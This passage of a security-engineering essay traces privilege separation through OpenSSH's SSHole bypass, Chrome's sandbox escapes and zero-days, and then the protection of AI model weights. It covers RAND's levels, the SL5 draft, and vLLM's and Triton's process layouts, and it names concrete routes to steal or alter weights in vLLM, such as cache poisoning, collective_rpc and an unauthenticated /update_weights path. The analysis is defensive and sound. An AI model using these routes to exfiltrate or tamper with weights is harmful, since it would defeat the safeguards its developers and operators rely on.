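The 2016 change fixed a security flaw. Rapid7's *Alpine Linux* (2017) explains that attackers could identify valid user names by sending large passwords and timing the responses (CVE-2016-6210). Borrowing a salt made the monitor do the same amount of work for every name.

Together, the changes meant that an over-long password made `crypt` fail and return `*`, which matched the `*` in the account's record, so the monitor approved the login. According to Alpine Linux's *Security advisory* (2026), the attack needed one connection and worked every time. It required enabled password logins, an account with `*`, and at least one other account with a real password. Systems that used PAM or glibc were unaffected.

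OpenSSH's default settings don't let root log in with a password, so many attackers would have gained only an ordinary account. But Alpine's official cloud images included an account that could become root without a password. These images were safe when first booted but became vulnerable once an administrator gave any account a password.

Nobody had reported the flaw in ten years. Kültekin points out that OpenSSH's developers test on OpenBSD and glibc, that musl's developers don't test the SSH daemon, and that most Linux distributions use PAM. On 30 October 2026, OpenSSH's developers fixed a bug four lines above the flaw without noticing the flaw itself. Kültekin found it four days later by building the daemon in many configurations and trying about 17,600 unusual logins on those builds, with the help of many AI agents.

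OpenSSH released version 10.6p2 on 5 November, the day after it learned of the flaw. *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security firm Previdian recorded the first attempted attack less than nine hours after the flaw appeared in the CVE catalogue. Previdian confirmed that an attacker had obtained root on one of its decoy machines. All eight attempts it had seen by then came from a single address. By 9 November, *Hackers Exploiting 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass in OpenSSH* (Arghire, 2026) had attributed the early attacks to botnets and cryptocurrency miners. *Weekly Security Brief* (Lee, 2026) reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, listed the flaw as exploited that day and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

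Privilege separation could not have helped, even with a perfect sandbox around the child, because the attacker did not need to control the child. The child forwarded the password as it should, and the monitor answered a permitted request and started a session with the account's rights.

OpenSSH's developers say the root cause is outside their program. The anoni.net community's *OpenSSH login bypass with long passwords on musl systems* (2026) cites a musl developer who blames OpenSSH for misusing `crypt`. Both positions are defensible, since musl had departed from the standard way of reporting failure and OpenSSH had not checked that the result was a hash. OpenSSH's fix now requires the result to have a minimum length. The more useful lesson for designers is that a trusted part's decisions can depend on the exact behaviour of a library its developers never tested it with.

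### Three programs instead of one

In May 2024, about six weeks before Qualys published its findings, OpenSSH's developers began to split the daemon into separate programs. Miller (2024) wrote in *Splitting sshd* that the aim was to put all privileged code in a separate program from the unprivileged code. Version 9.8 introduced `sshd-session` in July 2024, and version 10.0 added `sshd-auth` in April 2025.

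| Program | Work | Rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `sshd` | Waits for connections, checks the configuration, loads host keys and limits the number of unfinished logins | Root |
| `sshd-session` | Acts as monitor for one connection; another copy serves the user after login | Root as monitor, the user's rights afterwards |
| `sshd-auth` | Deals with the client until login is complete | Those of the unprivileged child |

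The first split made the listening program much smaller, because it no longer handles the SSH protocol. In the same release the developers removed the remaining support for running without privilege separation.

The second split changed what the child process inherits. A forked process keeps its parent's memory contents and layout, but one that then starts a different program gets new memory. OpenSSH (2025) explains that the code exposed before login now has an entirely separate address space from that of the code for the rest of the connection. An attacker who discovers where something is in `sshd-auth` therefore learns little about the monitor's layout. Secrets are also easier to control, because the monitor has to send the new program whatever it needs. A developer would now have to send a secret by mistake to expose it, rather than just forget to remove it. The system can also unload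 the login code after login, which saves a little memory.

OpenSSH has not yet fully met Miller's aim, because `sshd-session` still contains both the monitor and the code that serves a logged-in user. The split also does not make the monitor's code safer, so a bug like regreSSHion in `sshd-session` would still give an attacker root.

Version 9.8 made such an attack slower. The server now temporarily blocks addresses that repeatedly fail to log in, connect without finishing a login, or crash the server. The block might last 30 seconds at first, and it gets longer with repeated offences. An attack that needs 10,000 or more unfinished logins becomes much harder from one address, though an attacker with many addresses could avoid some of the delay.

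The state that one process passes to another at login has been a concern since 2002, when a developer wrote in a source comment that it needed careful checks. In its July 2026 notes for version 10.4, OpenSSH (2026) reports stricter encoding and validation of this state, which it says "somewhat further hardens" the server against captured processes. The developers also reorganised the configuration code so that one process can pass settings to another more exactly.

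Version 10.4 also made the daemon stop if its sandbox fails to start on Linux. Earlier versions logged an error and continued, so that the daemon would work on systems without the necessary kernel features. An administrator who missed the message could have run an unsandboxed child process without knowing it. Anyone who wants to run the daemon without the sandbox must now choose this when building it. Operators of a divided inference server would also have to decide whether it should keep running when a sandbox fails to start.

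OpenSSH 10.5, released in August 2026, reduced the work that the server does for clients that have not logged in. The server now checks whether it accepts a key's type before parsing the key, a change that Christopher Paul Rohlf of Anthropic suggested. Another change allows each host key at most one signature when a client asks the server to prove which keys it holds. This limits one way a client can obtain signatures after login, but it does not limit the signatures that a captured process can request from the monitor when the two ends replace their encryption keys.

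None of these changes would have prevented SSHole, where the fault lay in the monitor's decision.

### AI-found bugs and faster releases

OpenSSH's developers now receive many security reports from people using AI. They write in the version 10.5 release notes that many of these reports have no security impact under realistic assumptions, but that such reports are welcome, especially if a person has checked them and supplied a test or a fix (OpenSSH, 2026). In version 10.4, the developers had already fixed two file-copying bugs that an automated scanner had found in the client programs.

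The team's larger concern is that other people will find the same bugs. It has seen a number of cases in which AI tools found a bug and a different researcher then found it independently. Attackers who don't report bugs can probably find them too, so the team decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them for the next planned version. Version 10.4 came 95 days after version 10.3, and version 10.5 came 36 days after that.

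Miller went further in the announcement of the SSHole fix, reproduced in *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026). He wrote that AI agents had rediscovered bugs within hours, and called long embargoes "a dangerous practice that primarily benefits attackers". During an embargo, developers keep a flaw secret while they and their distributors prepare fixes. In 2002, de Raadt had withheld the details of the challenge-response bug for two days so that administrators could turn on privilege separation first, but Miller's team did not think it could safely delay much at all.

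Faster releases carry a risk, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Alpine's developers had to prepare updated packages at very short notice, and servers left unpatched overnight could have been under attack by morning. Containment therefore matters more, because if a flaw in the untrusted part becomes public before most servers have the fix, the boundary may be the only protection for a day or more. But the same AI tools can examine the trusted part, and Kültekin found SSHole in code that most people had considered too dull to study. A small trusted part is still an advantage, since defenders can search all of it with these tools before an attacker does.

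### Does the record support the two-thirds estimate?

Provos and colleagues estimated in 2003 that privilege separation would stop about two thirds of new bugs from giving an attacker special rights. The fairest test of this estimate is memory errors that could have led to root in an undivided daemon. Of those described here, the boundary contained the AES-GCM bug, the 2022 double free and the race in the child, but not the race that Dowd reported in 2006 or its return in 2020.

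That is three out of five, or three out of four if the race condition counts once. Both shares are close to the estimate, but so few cases can hardly confirm it. With three out of five, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 15% to 95%. The list is also incomplete, and some entries are hard to assign. In September 2003, for example, the developers fixed an error (CVE-2003-0693) in buffer-handling code that both the monitor and the child used.

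The three interface flaws do not belong in this count because they would not have existed in an undivided daemon, and each was useless unless an attacker had already compromised the child process. However, they show that the estimate was too simple, because an attacker could have combined one of them with a bug in the child to gain root. An attacker could have used the PAM flaws this way from 2003 to 2015.

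SSHole and the certificate flaw should not be counted either, since they would have been equally serious without privilege separation. Including them would bring the share of contained flaws below half. The 2003 estimate measured how much of the code ran with special privileges. That is a reasonable guide to where memory errors will be but a poor guide to wrong login decisions, because the design deliberately puts all login decisions in the privileged code.

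A simple count of public records would also treat very different risks as equal. OSV rates the severity of the 2016 shared-memory flaw at 7.8 out of 10, although an attacker first had to take control of the child process. Intruder's *CVE-2026-123158* (2026) rates SSHole at 8.1, and attackers were exploiting that flaw within hours. Fluid Attacks' catalogue entry *Asymmetric denial of service In openssh* covers a hardware attack in which someone with an account on the machine disturbs its memory chips until a bit flips in the monitor's record of a password check. OpenSSH's developers dispute the entry because they don't think it is an application's job to correct weak hardware.

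The number of reports also depends on how hard people look. AI tools have increased the number of reports in 2026, but this does not mean the code has become worse. As with Site Isolation, containment may also reduce the evidence that it works, because researchers have less reason to turn a bug in the child into a working attack. Nobody can count the flaws that attackers have found and kept secret.

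Every OpenSSH flaw that gave an attacker root also gave access to the host key, whether it began in the monitor, in a library or with a login granted by mistake.

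## 2019 to 2026: Chrome's security record after Site Isolation

Real attacks provide more evidence about Chrome than about OpenSSH, because governments and their spyware suppliers pay for ways into browsers. Since Site Isolation, an attacker who compromises a renderer should get one site's data and little else. To go further, the attacker needs another flaw, which may be in the browser process, the messages it accepts, the graphics process that all sites share, or the operating system.

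### How often attackers got in

Google counts a flaw as an exploited zero-day if attackers used it before a fix was public. Google's review of 2021, *The More You Know, The More You Know You Don't Know* (Stone, 2022), lists 14 in Chrome, a record at the time. Ten let an attacker run code in a renderer, two escaped the sandbox, one leaked information, and one opened web pages in other Android apps.

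Later counts of exploited Chrome zero-days are lower. The news site BleepingComputer listed nine for 2022, eight for 2023 and ten for 2024, although three of the ten came from a hacking contest rather than attacks. ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) gives eight for 2025, and Kovacs's *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (2026) gives eight for 2026 as of 10 November.

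Google's review of 2025, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts 90 exploited zero-days across all products and gives no separate figure for Chrome. Browsers accounted for less than 10%, or eight at most. ThaiCERT's count for Chrome alone would leave none of those for Safari or Firefox, so the two sources probably classify some flaws differently. Charrier and colleagues see a marked fall since 2021 and 2022, which they explain by saying that browsers have become harder to attack and attackers have become better at hiding. The counts can't show how much each contributed.

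These are the eight from 2026:

| Flaw | Faulty component | Where that code runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-2441 | CSS, which controls how pages look | Renderer |
| CVE-2026-3909 | Skia, a 2D graphics library | Renderer and graphics process |
| CVE-2026-3910 | V8, the JavaScript engine | Renderer |
| CVE-2026-5281 | Dawn, which gives pages access to the graphics processor | Graphics process |
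| CVE-2026-11645 | V8 | Renderer |
| CVE-2026-85046 | V8 | Renderer |
| CVE-2026-87491 | V8 | Renderer |
| CVE-2026-125350 | XML | Renderer |

V8 accounts for half of them. Google found one of the V8 flaws and the Skia flaw itself and fixed both within two days, according to ITdaily's *Google patches two actively exploited Chrome zero-days*. In early September, attackers were using two more. *Google’s Chrome Update Patches Sixth Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reported CVE-2026-85046, which *Billions Of Chrome Users Urged To Update Now Over $1K 0-Day Flaw* (Lilly, 2026) places in V8. Days later, Google fixed CVE-2026-87491, which it rated only medium in severity, according to The News International's *Google fixes Chrome security flaw already being used against users* (2026), even though attackers had found it first.

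Six of the eight flaws are in code that normally runs in a renderer. According to the official description of the XML flaw in Intruder's *CVE-2026-125350* (2026), an attacker could run code "inside the sandbox". The descriptions of the CSS flaw and CVE-2026-11645 are similar. The description of the Dawn flaw, in Help Net Security's *Google fixes Chrome zero-day with in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-5281)* (2026), assumes that the attacker has already compromised a renderer, so this flaw is useful at a later stage of an attack.

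In both 2021 and 2026, known renderer flaws far outnumbered known escapes. Some attackers may have wanted only the data inside the renderer. Others probably escaped through an undiscovered flaw or through one in Windows, Android or a graphics driver, which would appear in another company's count. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* suggests that attackers probably combined CVE-2026-11645 with an escape, but nobody had published details of the attacks. The Chrome counts are therefore a poor measure of how often attackers captured whole computers, though they measure renderer captures reasonably well.

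### Pages of one site in one process

Site Isolation keeps sites apart, but pages from the same site can still share a renderer process. Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues (2021) exploited this in *Spook.js*, a Spectre attack written in JavaScript. It could read the entire address space of the process running it, whereas an earlier demonstration by Google had reached only part of that space. When the attacker's page shared a process with another page from the same site, the attack could read that page's contents, including a password the browser had filled in automatically.

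The attacker first needs a page on the victim's site, which is easy to get if a company lets customers publish pages with their own scripts on subdomains of its login domain. The company can prevent the attack by moving customers' pages to a different registered domain.

Chrome also sometimes ran several browser extensions in one process, so a malicious extension could read user names and passwords from LastPass, a password manager. Google responded by keeping extensions in separate processes.

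Spook.js worked without a bug in Chrome's process boundary because separating sites from each other does not protect everything within a site, a limit that Reis and colleagues had acknowledged. Site Isolation's own code has flaws too. Debian's package tracker lists one from November 2026 (CVE-2026-121029) in ORB, the successor to the CORB filter, that let an attacker bypass the separation between sites. Google rated it low severity.

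### Flaws in the messages between processes

Chrome's processes exchange messages through Mojo, which uses a library called ipcz to deliver them. The browser process can check a request against a renderer's site lock only after ipcz has delivered the request, so a flaw in ipcz can give an attacker something that no request was meant to provide.

Spies used such a flaw, CVE-2025-2783, in 2025. The security company Kaspersky discovered the attacks and found that a victim only had to click a link in Chrome on Windows. The targets were mostly in Russia and Belarus and included universities, research centres, banks and government agencies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited in Attacks by Mem3nt0 mori*. The Record reports that Kaspersky believed a state was behind the campaign but did not name one. Researchers later linked the tools to Memento Labs, a spyware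 company.

The flaw involved handles, the numbers that Windows programs use to refer to open files, threads and other objects. An ordinary handle refers to one object in one process's table. A few special values mean "the current thread" or "the current process", so what they refer to depends on which thread or process uses them. Charrier and colleagues explain that Chrome failed to check for one of these values when passing handles between processes. An attacker who had captured a renderer could exploit this mistake to obtain a handle the renderer should not have had, and then run code in a more privileged process.

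This was a logic error, so it could also have occurred in code written in a memory-safe language. Firefox's developers then found a related flaw in their own browser. Two teams had overlooked the same feature of Windows, which suggests the mistake was easy to make.

On 22 April 2025, a researcher known as Micky reported another escape, CVE-2025-4609. Google fixed it in mid-May and paid $250,000, the highest reward in its programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*. This flaw was also in ipcz, and an earlier Chrome bug had inspired Micky's search, according to Risky Bulletin's *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug*.

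OpenSSH's interface is less exposed to this kind of mistake because its monitor sends open files to the child but does not need to accept any in return, while Chrome's processes pass handles in both directions. A process that holds model weights could follow OpenSSH by accepting only plain data from the untrusted part.

In a third case, Google's AI tools found in early 2026 that a compromised renderer could make the browser process read files on the user's disk. Chrome's check on `file` addresses, in place since 2008, should have prevented this. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the bug had been in the code for more than 13 years. Google does not report any attack that used it, but nobody could rule one out over such a long period.

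A renderer can also attack the operating system without going through the browser process. Charrier and colleagues describe an Android flaw (CVE-2025-48543) that attackers could reach from a compromised renderer by sending a malformed object to a system service. The service rebuilt the object incorrectly, which let the attacker run code with system privileges. So a renderer's interface includes every service the sandbox lets it contact, as well as the messages Chrome's developers designed.

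### Why the graphics process is a weak point

Drawing a modern page quickly requires a graphics processor. Chrome's renderers send drawing commands to one graphics process, which checks them and passes them to the manufacturer's driver, so the renderers don't have direct access to the processor.

This keeps the driver away from renderers but makes the graphics process an attractive target. Arntz (2026), in *21 critical vulnerabilities in the latest Chrome update*, explains that the graphics process has more rights than a renderer and that web sites control much of its input. A page can supply drawing commands, blocks of data and shaders, which are small programs for the graphics processor. Part of the driver runs inside the graphics process as a library and another part runs in the kernel, so an attacker who takes over the process is one step closer to the kernel. The process also handles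 graphics from all sites, so taking it over may expose data that Site Isolation keeps in separate renderers.

CVE-2025-6558 shows how attackers use this position. Some Android phones have Mali graphics chips, whose library wrote outside its intended memory when given a particular sequence of drawing commands, and Chrome did not block that sequence. Charrier and colleagues found attackers combining this flaw with one in the renderer and another in the Linux kernel. Google added a check to ANGLE, the part of Chrome that translates web graphics commands for each device, so that the sequence no longer reaches the library.

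Attackers used a similar combination on phones with Qualcomm's Adreno graphics. Another 2025 flaw (CVE-2025-14174) affected Apple devices, where ANGLE gave the driver the wrong size for a buffer. Charrier and colleagues point out that each browser sandbox escape identified that year depended on a particular operating system or piece of hardware, so an attacker had to know what device the victim used or prepare several versions.

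An attacker may not always need to compromise a renderer first, because web pages are allowed to send graphics commands and a renderer that is working properly will forward them. ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2026-12726-1* (2026) lists two Chrome flaws that illustrate the difference. One, in the code that combines parts of a page into a picture, could help an attacker "who had compromised the renderer process" to escape the sandbox. The other, in Dawn on Android, could allow an escape from a malicious page alone. The list rates the severity of the first at 8.3 out of 10 and the second at 9.6.

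Graphics flaws were still common in late 2026. The 1 December update fixed 229 flaws, and several of the 21 critical ones were in ANGLE. Google (2026) also lists a critical ANGLE flaw for Chrome 152, and Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists critical flaws in WebGL, the older web graphics standard, for Chrome 153.

An inference server is in much the same position as Chrome's GPU process, since one process serves many users and depends on an accelerator vendor's library and driver. Chrome lets any website send its own shaders, whereas the operator of an inference server usually controls which calculations run on the accelerator. This control protects the server only as long as users can't submit code for the accelerator.

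### The Rule of Two

Chromium's developers use a guideline called the Rule of Two to decide when code needs a sandbox. A piece of code may have at most two of these properties:

- it handles untrusted input;
- it is in an unsafe language, such as C or C++;
- it has high privilege.

Under Chrome's Rule of Two, code may not combine untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privilege. A C++ image decoder that reads files from the web already has the first two, so it must run in a process with few privileges. To run it in the browser process, its developers have to write it in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which prevents most memory errors.

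Charrier and colleagues describe what happened when Samsung broke this rule. A service on its phones scanned the user's pictures and parsed them with a C++ library inside a process that could read the whole photo collection. Attackers sent malicious images, apparently over WhatsApp. A single memory error in the library (CVE-2025-21042) let them take over the service and obtain all the user's images and videos without having to escape a sandbox. The same flaw in Chrome's image decoder would have given them control of only one renderer process.

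Removing privilege has been slow even in Chrome. Its network code now runs in a separate process, but in early 2026 the developers were still only experimenting with sandboxing it on Windows (Bawa 2026, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*). Without the sandbox, an attacker who takes over the process still has many of the user's rights.

The other way to satisfy the rule is to change the language. Google is using Rust to replace parts of Chrome that have had many bugs, including data parsers, image decoders and font code. It has also started to rewrite `ChildProcessSecurityPolicy`, the browser-process code that decides what each renderer may access. Bawa reports that the team has eliminated almost all cases in which this code failed a check because it lacked information it needed.

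Google also wants to use Rust to run complex new features inside the browser process without a sandbox, which would avoid the overhead of a separate process. This partly reverses privilege separation. It is reasonable for a parser whose main danger is a memory error. It is riskier for code that makes decisions, because Rust would not have prevented the handle mistake in ipcz or a wrong login decision like SSHole, and no sandbox would contain a bug in the browser process.

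### Protection inside the process

V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, is hard to secure by rewriting it in a memory-safe language. It translates JavaScript into machine code, and if it makes a wrong assumption about the script, that code may access the wrong memory even if the translator itself has no memory errors. Groß (2024) found in *The V8 Sandbox* that every Chrome attack discovered from 2021 to 2023 started with memory corruption in a renderer, and that 60% of those flaws were in V8.

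The V8 sandbox limits the damage an attacker can do within the renderer. V8 reserves a very large range of addresses and keeps JavaScript objects inside it. Without the sandbox, an object might contain a full memory address, which an attacker could change to reach anything in the process. With the sandbox, V8 instead stores a distance from the start of the range, and even the largest distance it can store falls within the range. To refer to something outside the range, an object stores an index into a table that the attacker shouldn't be able to change. Groß measured a slowdown of about 1% or less on standard browser benchmarks.

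Neither a separate process nor the operating system enforces this boundary, and V8's developers need to find every place where corrupted data could affect code outside it. It is unclear from the public descriptions of the 2026 V8 zero-days whether attackers also had to get past the boundary, so those bugs don't show how well it works. Even when it works, an attacker may be able to read or change the page's own JavaScript data.

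Another common error is use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory that it has already released. The CSS, Dawn and XML zero-days of 2026 were all use-after-free errors. Google's MiraclePtr counts the protected pointers that still refer to each piece of memory. If the program releases the memory too early, MiraclePtr overwrites the contents and blocks its reuse until none of those pointers remain. The attacker can then crash the program but usually can't control what it reads.

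In *Use-after-freedom* (2022), Taylor, Nowierski and Hara expected MiraclePtr to protect against about half of the use-after-free bugs in the browser process. MiraclePtr increased that process's memory use by 4.5–6.5% on Windows and 3.5–5% on Android. Google is now adding a related technique, MiracleObject, to the main thread of the graphics process. Google's target is to neutralise up to 90% of such bugs there, and it accepts some loss of speed in exchange.

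Google has also been replacing code that handles a pointer and a length separately with types that keep the two together and check every access. It reports that 97% of Chrome's own code now compiles without warnings about unsafe buffers. That figure excludes Skia, ANGLE and Dawn, where many of the serious recent bugs have been, and Google is extending the work to them. It expects diminishing returns from such protections within a few years, because checks made while a program runs add more overhead than guarantees made when it compiles.

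### AI-assisted bug finding in 2026

Google had used language models to search for Chrome bugs since 2023, but the number of bugs rose sharply in 2026. By March, Google had received more outside reports than in all of 2025. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major versions combined. By the end of July, the year's total had passed 1,800, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*.

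In Google's system, AI agents search the source code using Chrome's history and a record of its earlier vulnerabilities. Developers add files that describe which data each component may trust, and another agent uses them to criticise the findings. These files matter because, in a divided program, a missing check is a security bug only if the data comes from the other side of a boundary. Further agents propose fixes and write tests, and a developer reviews the result. In May, automatic checks on new code stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before they reached users.

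Outside researchers have similar tools. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how a team used several AI models to build an attack that starts in V8 and takes control of the graphics process. The attack needed five vulnerabilities and took three months of part-time work to build. Chrome's layers made the attack longer, but that is not much work for an intelligence agency, and building such attacks is likely to get faster.

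The number of fixes is a poor measure of how dangerous Chrome has become. Fixes increased many times over between 2025 and 2026, while the number of exploited zero-days stayed near eight. Many of the newly fixed bugs had been in Chrome for years, and attackers can no longer use them against an updated browser.

But attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw, as OpenSSH's developers found. Google is moving from monthly major versions to one every two weeks, and is testing two security updates a week. Some distributors can't keep up. In mid-November, Debian's tracker listed 303 open Chromium security issues in its stable release. Users add to the delay when they postpone restarting the browser. Google is working on a way to replace the renderer and graphics processes with fixed versions while Chrome stays open, which is possible only because they are separate processes.

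### What escaping costs an attacker

Attackers can still escape Chrome's sandbox 18 years after the original 2008 design. The message library failed twice within months, serious flaws keep turning up in the graphics process, and the check on local files had a gap for more than a decade. If the 2008 design is read as a promise that web pages cannot reach the user's files, that promise has been broken repeatedly.

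Attacks have also become much harder. Before Chrome's sandbox, an attacker needed only one browser bug to control the user's account. The attack on Mali phones had to combine three bugs, the third of which was in the operating system. Calif needed five without leaving Chrome. Google can stop such an attack by fixing any one of its bugs.

Requiring more bugs does not make an attack proportionally harder, because one team can look for all of them with the same tools. The price of a sandbox escape is also uncertain. Google's $250,000 reward in 2025 suggests that good escapes were rare. In 2026 it paid $25,000 for a critical ANGLE flaw reported in March and $2,500 for a critical WebGL flaw reported in August. Report quality may explain some of that difference, and Google had changed its reward rules to discourage reports that duplicate its own findings.

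For most people, the added difficulty of an attack is the more important fact, since few attackers will use several rare bugs on an ordinary user. It is less reassuring for someone who guards a single very valuable secret. The spies who used CVE-2025-2783, a sandbox escape, targeted universities and government offices, and a leading developer's model weights would probably be worth more to them. But unlike Google, which has to wait for users to restart Chrome, the developer can restart its own servers as soon as a fix is ready.

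## 2023 to 2026: how machine learning systems are divided today and how they have been broken

Popular inference servers already run as several processes, and often one process handles user requests while another loads the weights. Their developers divided them mainly for speed and convenience, and the processes usually have the same privileges. An attacker who takes over the user-facing process can therefore often reach the weights without exploiting a second flaw. Security researchers have recommended much stricter arrangements since 2024, but most of what they describe is advice, and some of it depends on features that current chips lack.

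### RAND's five levels

RAND based its 2024 recommendations on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures that protect weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control and logging |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, and encrypted in storage |
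| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access only through interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data; only audited, signed code decrypts weights |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND presents the levels as benchmarks for security teams to adapt and does not claim that any company meets them.

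From SL3 upwards, RAND's advice resembles privilege separation. Even authorised staff should not be able to read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. Code that handles the weights should offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible. RAND suggests three ways to arrange this, and an organisation can use different ones for different purposes.

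One safeguard is an interface that the security team has reviewed. For a public service, the interface could accept only text and return only tokens or their scores, much as OpenSSH's monitor accepts a hash and returns a signature. Reviewers have to consider repeated requests, because an attacker can copy every weight by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight by its position. RAND warns that a function that runs the model with any error measure the caller chooses can also reveal the weights.

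Another defence is to let researchers run any code next to the weights but limit how much data can leave, for example to 400 KB per hour. At that rate, copying two terabytes would take about 570 years. But an attacker might keep only four bits of each weight, which would cut the time for a trillion-weight model to about 140 years, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be useful alone. RAND therefore advises assuming that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they look. OpenSSH and Chrome have no equivalent defence, because a key or a cookie is small enough to fit into a single reply.

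The third is a computer on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. Researchers can work freely there, but the arrangement is expensive and hard to extend to many people.

Some of the experts considered output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail to stop attackers and badly hinder legitimate users. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows meet none of the three conditions. For example, popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals give the user full access to the weights.

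SL4 adds a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the rest of the machine is not supposed to read. The code inside it decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the response. For SL5, RAND wants a machine learning device similar to a hardware security module, which uses cryptographic keys without ever releasing them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

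### Work on the highest level, and what laboratories do

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), proposes "Weight Enclaves", small networks inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Only systems that need direct access to the weights run in an enclave, including those for training, inference and research on a model's internals. Everything else stays outside, including experiments that AI models run. Code must be tested and signed before it can run in an enclave, and hardware limits the data that can leave.

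The draft applies least privilege to whole computer networks. It covers development, training and internal use, but its network has no publicly accessible components, so it leaves out the hardest case for an inference server, which is answering customers. A company that sells access to its best model would need another arrangement for the servers that do this.

Signing code does not fully solve the problem inside the enclave either. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine several permitted operations to get data out, and that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest allowing only fixed sequences of operations that someone has checked both separately and in combination. They also want accelerators to be able to refuse access to their host computer. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this protection still depends on a trusted execution environment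 in the main processor.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach SL5. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same security levels to research ideas, mainly by limiting who knows the complete idea. Output limits are much less useful for protecting ideas, because a few lines of code or a short conversation can give away an important insight.

There is much less public information about what laboratories do. Anthropic and OpenAI published policies in 2023 that tie security to a model's capabilities, but in 2024 RAND found that such policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Security staff from both companies contributed to the SL5 draft, which says that this does not imply endorsement and that some of its requirements depart significantly from current practice. Even SL2 forbids keeping weights on researchers' own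 hardware and laptops. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the task force's director says that this still happens sometimes, though it should become less common.

### One request in vLLM

Open-source servers are easier to examine. vLLM is one of the most widely used, and its *Architecture Overview* describes its processes. Suppose a user sends a photo and a question to a model that is spread over four graphics processors (GPUs).

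The API server process receives the web request, loads the photo and turns the text into tokens. It sends the result to the engine core process through a socket, using the ZeroMQ messaging library. The engine core decides which users' requests to run together and manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token.

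The engine core then gives the work to four worker processes, one for each GPU. Each worker runs its part of the calculation using the share of the weights it loaded when the server started. The new tokens return through the engine core to the API server, which sends the answer to the user as text. This set-up has six processes, and an eight-GPU example from vLLM has 17.

Only vLLM's workers need the weights, so on a diagram vLLM looks much like a privilege-separated program, with the API server as the untrusted part and the workers holding the weights.

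### A split for speed

According to the same document, this layout is meant to "separate concerns and maximize throughput". Red Hat's *vLLM V1* (2025), which introduced the redesign, lists simple code, very little delay from the main processor, combined optimisations and good default settings as its goals. None of these aims is about security. GPUs are expensive, so it makes sense not to leave one waiting while another processor decodes a photo.

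Security would also require different rights. The guide vLLM's *Security* mentions running the main process and the workers under different user accounts, or in separate containers, as an optional precaution for servers that use Ray, a system for running programs on many machines. In the ordinary layout, one command starts all the processes, and they normally run under one account. An attacker who captures the API server then has several ways to get the weights:

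- Open the weight files, which are often in the same folder as the tokenizer's files.
- Inspect or take control of a worker, unless something like Linux's Yama module prevents it.
- Change a file in vLLM's cache folder. vLLM doesn't verify these files, and some can contain code, so a worker might run the attacker's code the next time it starts.

Separate accounts would close these routes if the operator also set the file permissions correctly, but they would not fix the interface. Plug-ins in the API server can use the `collective_rpc` function to run arbitrary methods on the engine, and an attacker who controls the API server could probably do the same. If the untrusted part can choose any method, the trusted part cannot effectively protect its secret. OpenSSH's monitor, by contrast, answers only five kinds of request after login.

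An attacker can make some of the dangerous requests without capturing a process. vLLM can require an API key, but it checks the key only for URL paths that begin with certain prefixes. On servers that generate text, it doesn't check the key for `/update_weights`, so someone who can reach that path may be able to change the model, though not copy it. The vLLM project advises operators to put another server in front that admits only requests for the paths they want to expose.

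The connections between machines are also unprotected. vLLM sends some of the data between them using PyTorch, a machine learning library. For performance reasons, PyTorch's communication system has no authorisation step. It sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. The guide tells operators to keep this traffic on an isolated network.

vLLM's newer *Renderer APIs* and *Derenderer APIs* come closer to a useful division. The *Renderer APIs* let an operator prepare text and images on a machine without a GPU, and the *Derenderer APIs* do the same for output, including turning tokens back into text and parsing tool calls. The engine can then take in and return tokens. The name is unrelated to Chrome's renderer, and the stated benefits are flexible deployment and being able to reuse vLLM's code in other systems. But an operator who puts this front end on its own machine,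 with no weight files or shared cache, removes all three routes above. The operator still has to restrict what the front end can request from the engine.

### Triton's separate Python process

Nvidia's Triton is an inference server that can run models from many machine learning frameworks. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains how Triton handles models written in Python. C++ code receives each request and passes it to a separate "stub" process, which loads and runs the model. Models from other frameworks sometimes use the same Python component for part of their work.

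The two sides exchange data through named shared memory, a region that another program can open if it knows the name and has permission. This is fast because they don't have to copy large blocks of data through a socket, but it makes the boundary depend partly on keeping the name private. As in vLLM, the model runs in a different process from the code that first receives the request, but the processes share a complicated data structure that either side can change.

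### Five flaws and where they landed

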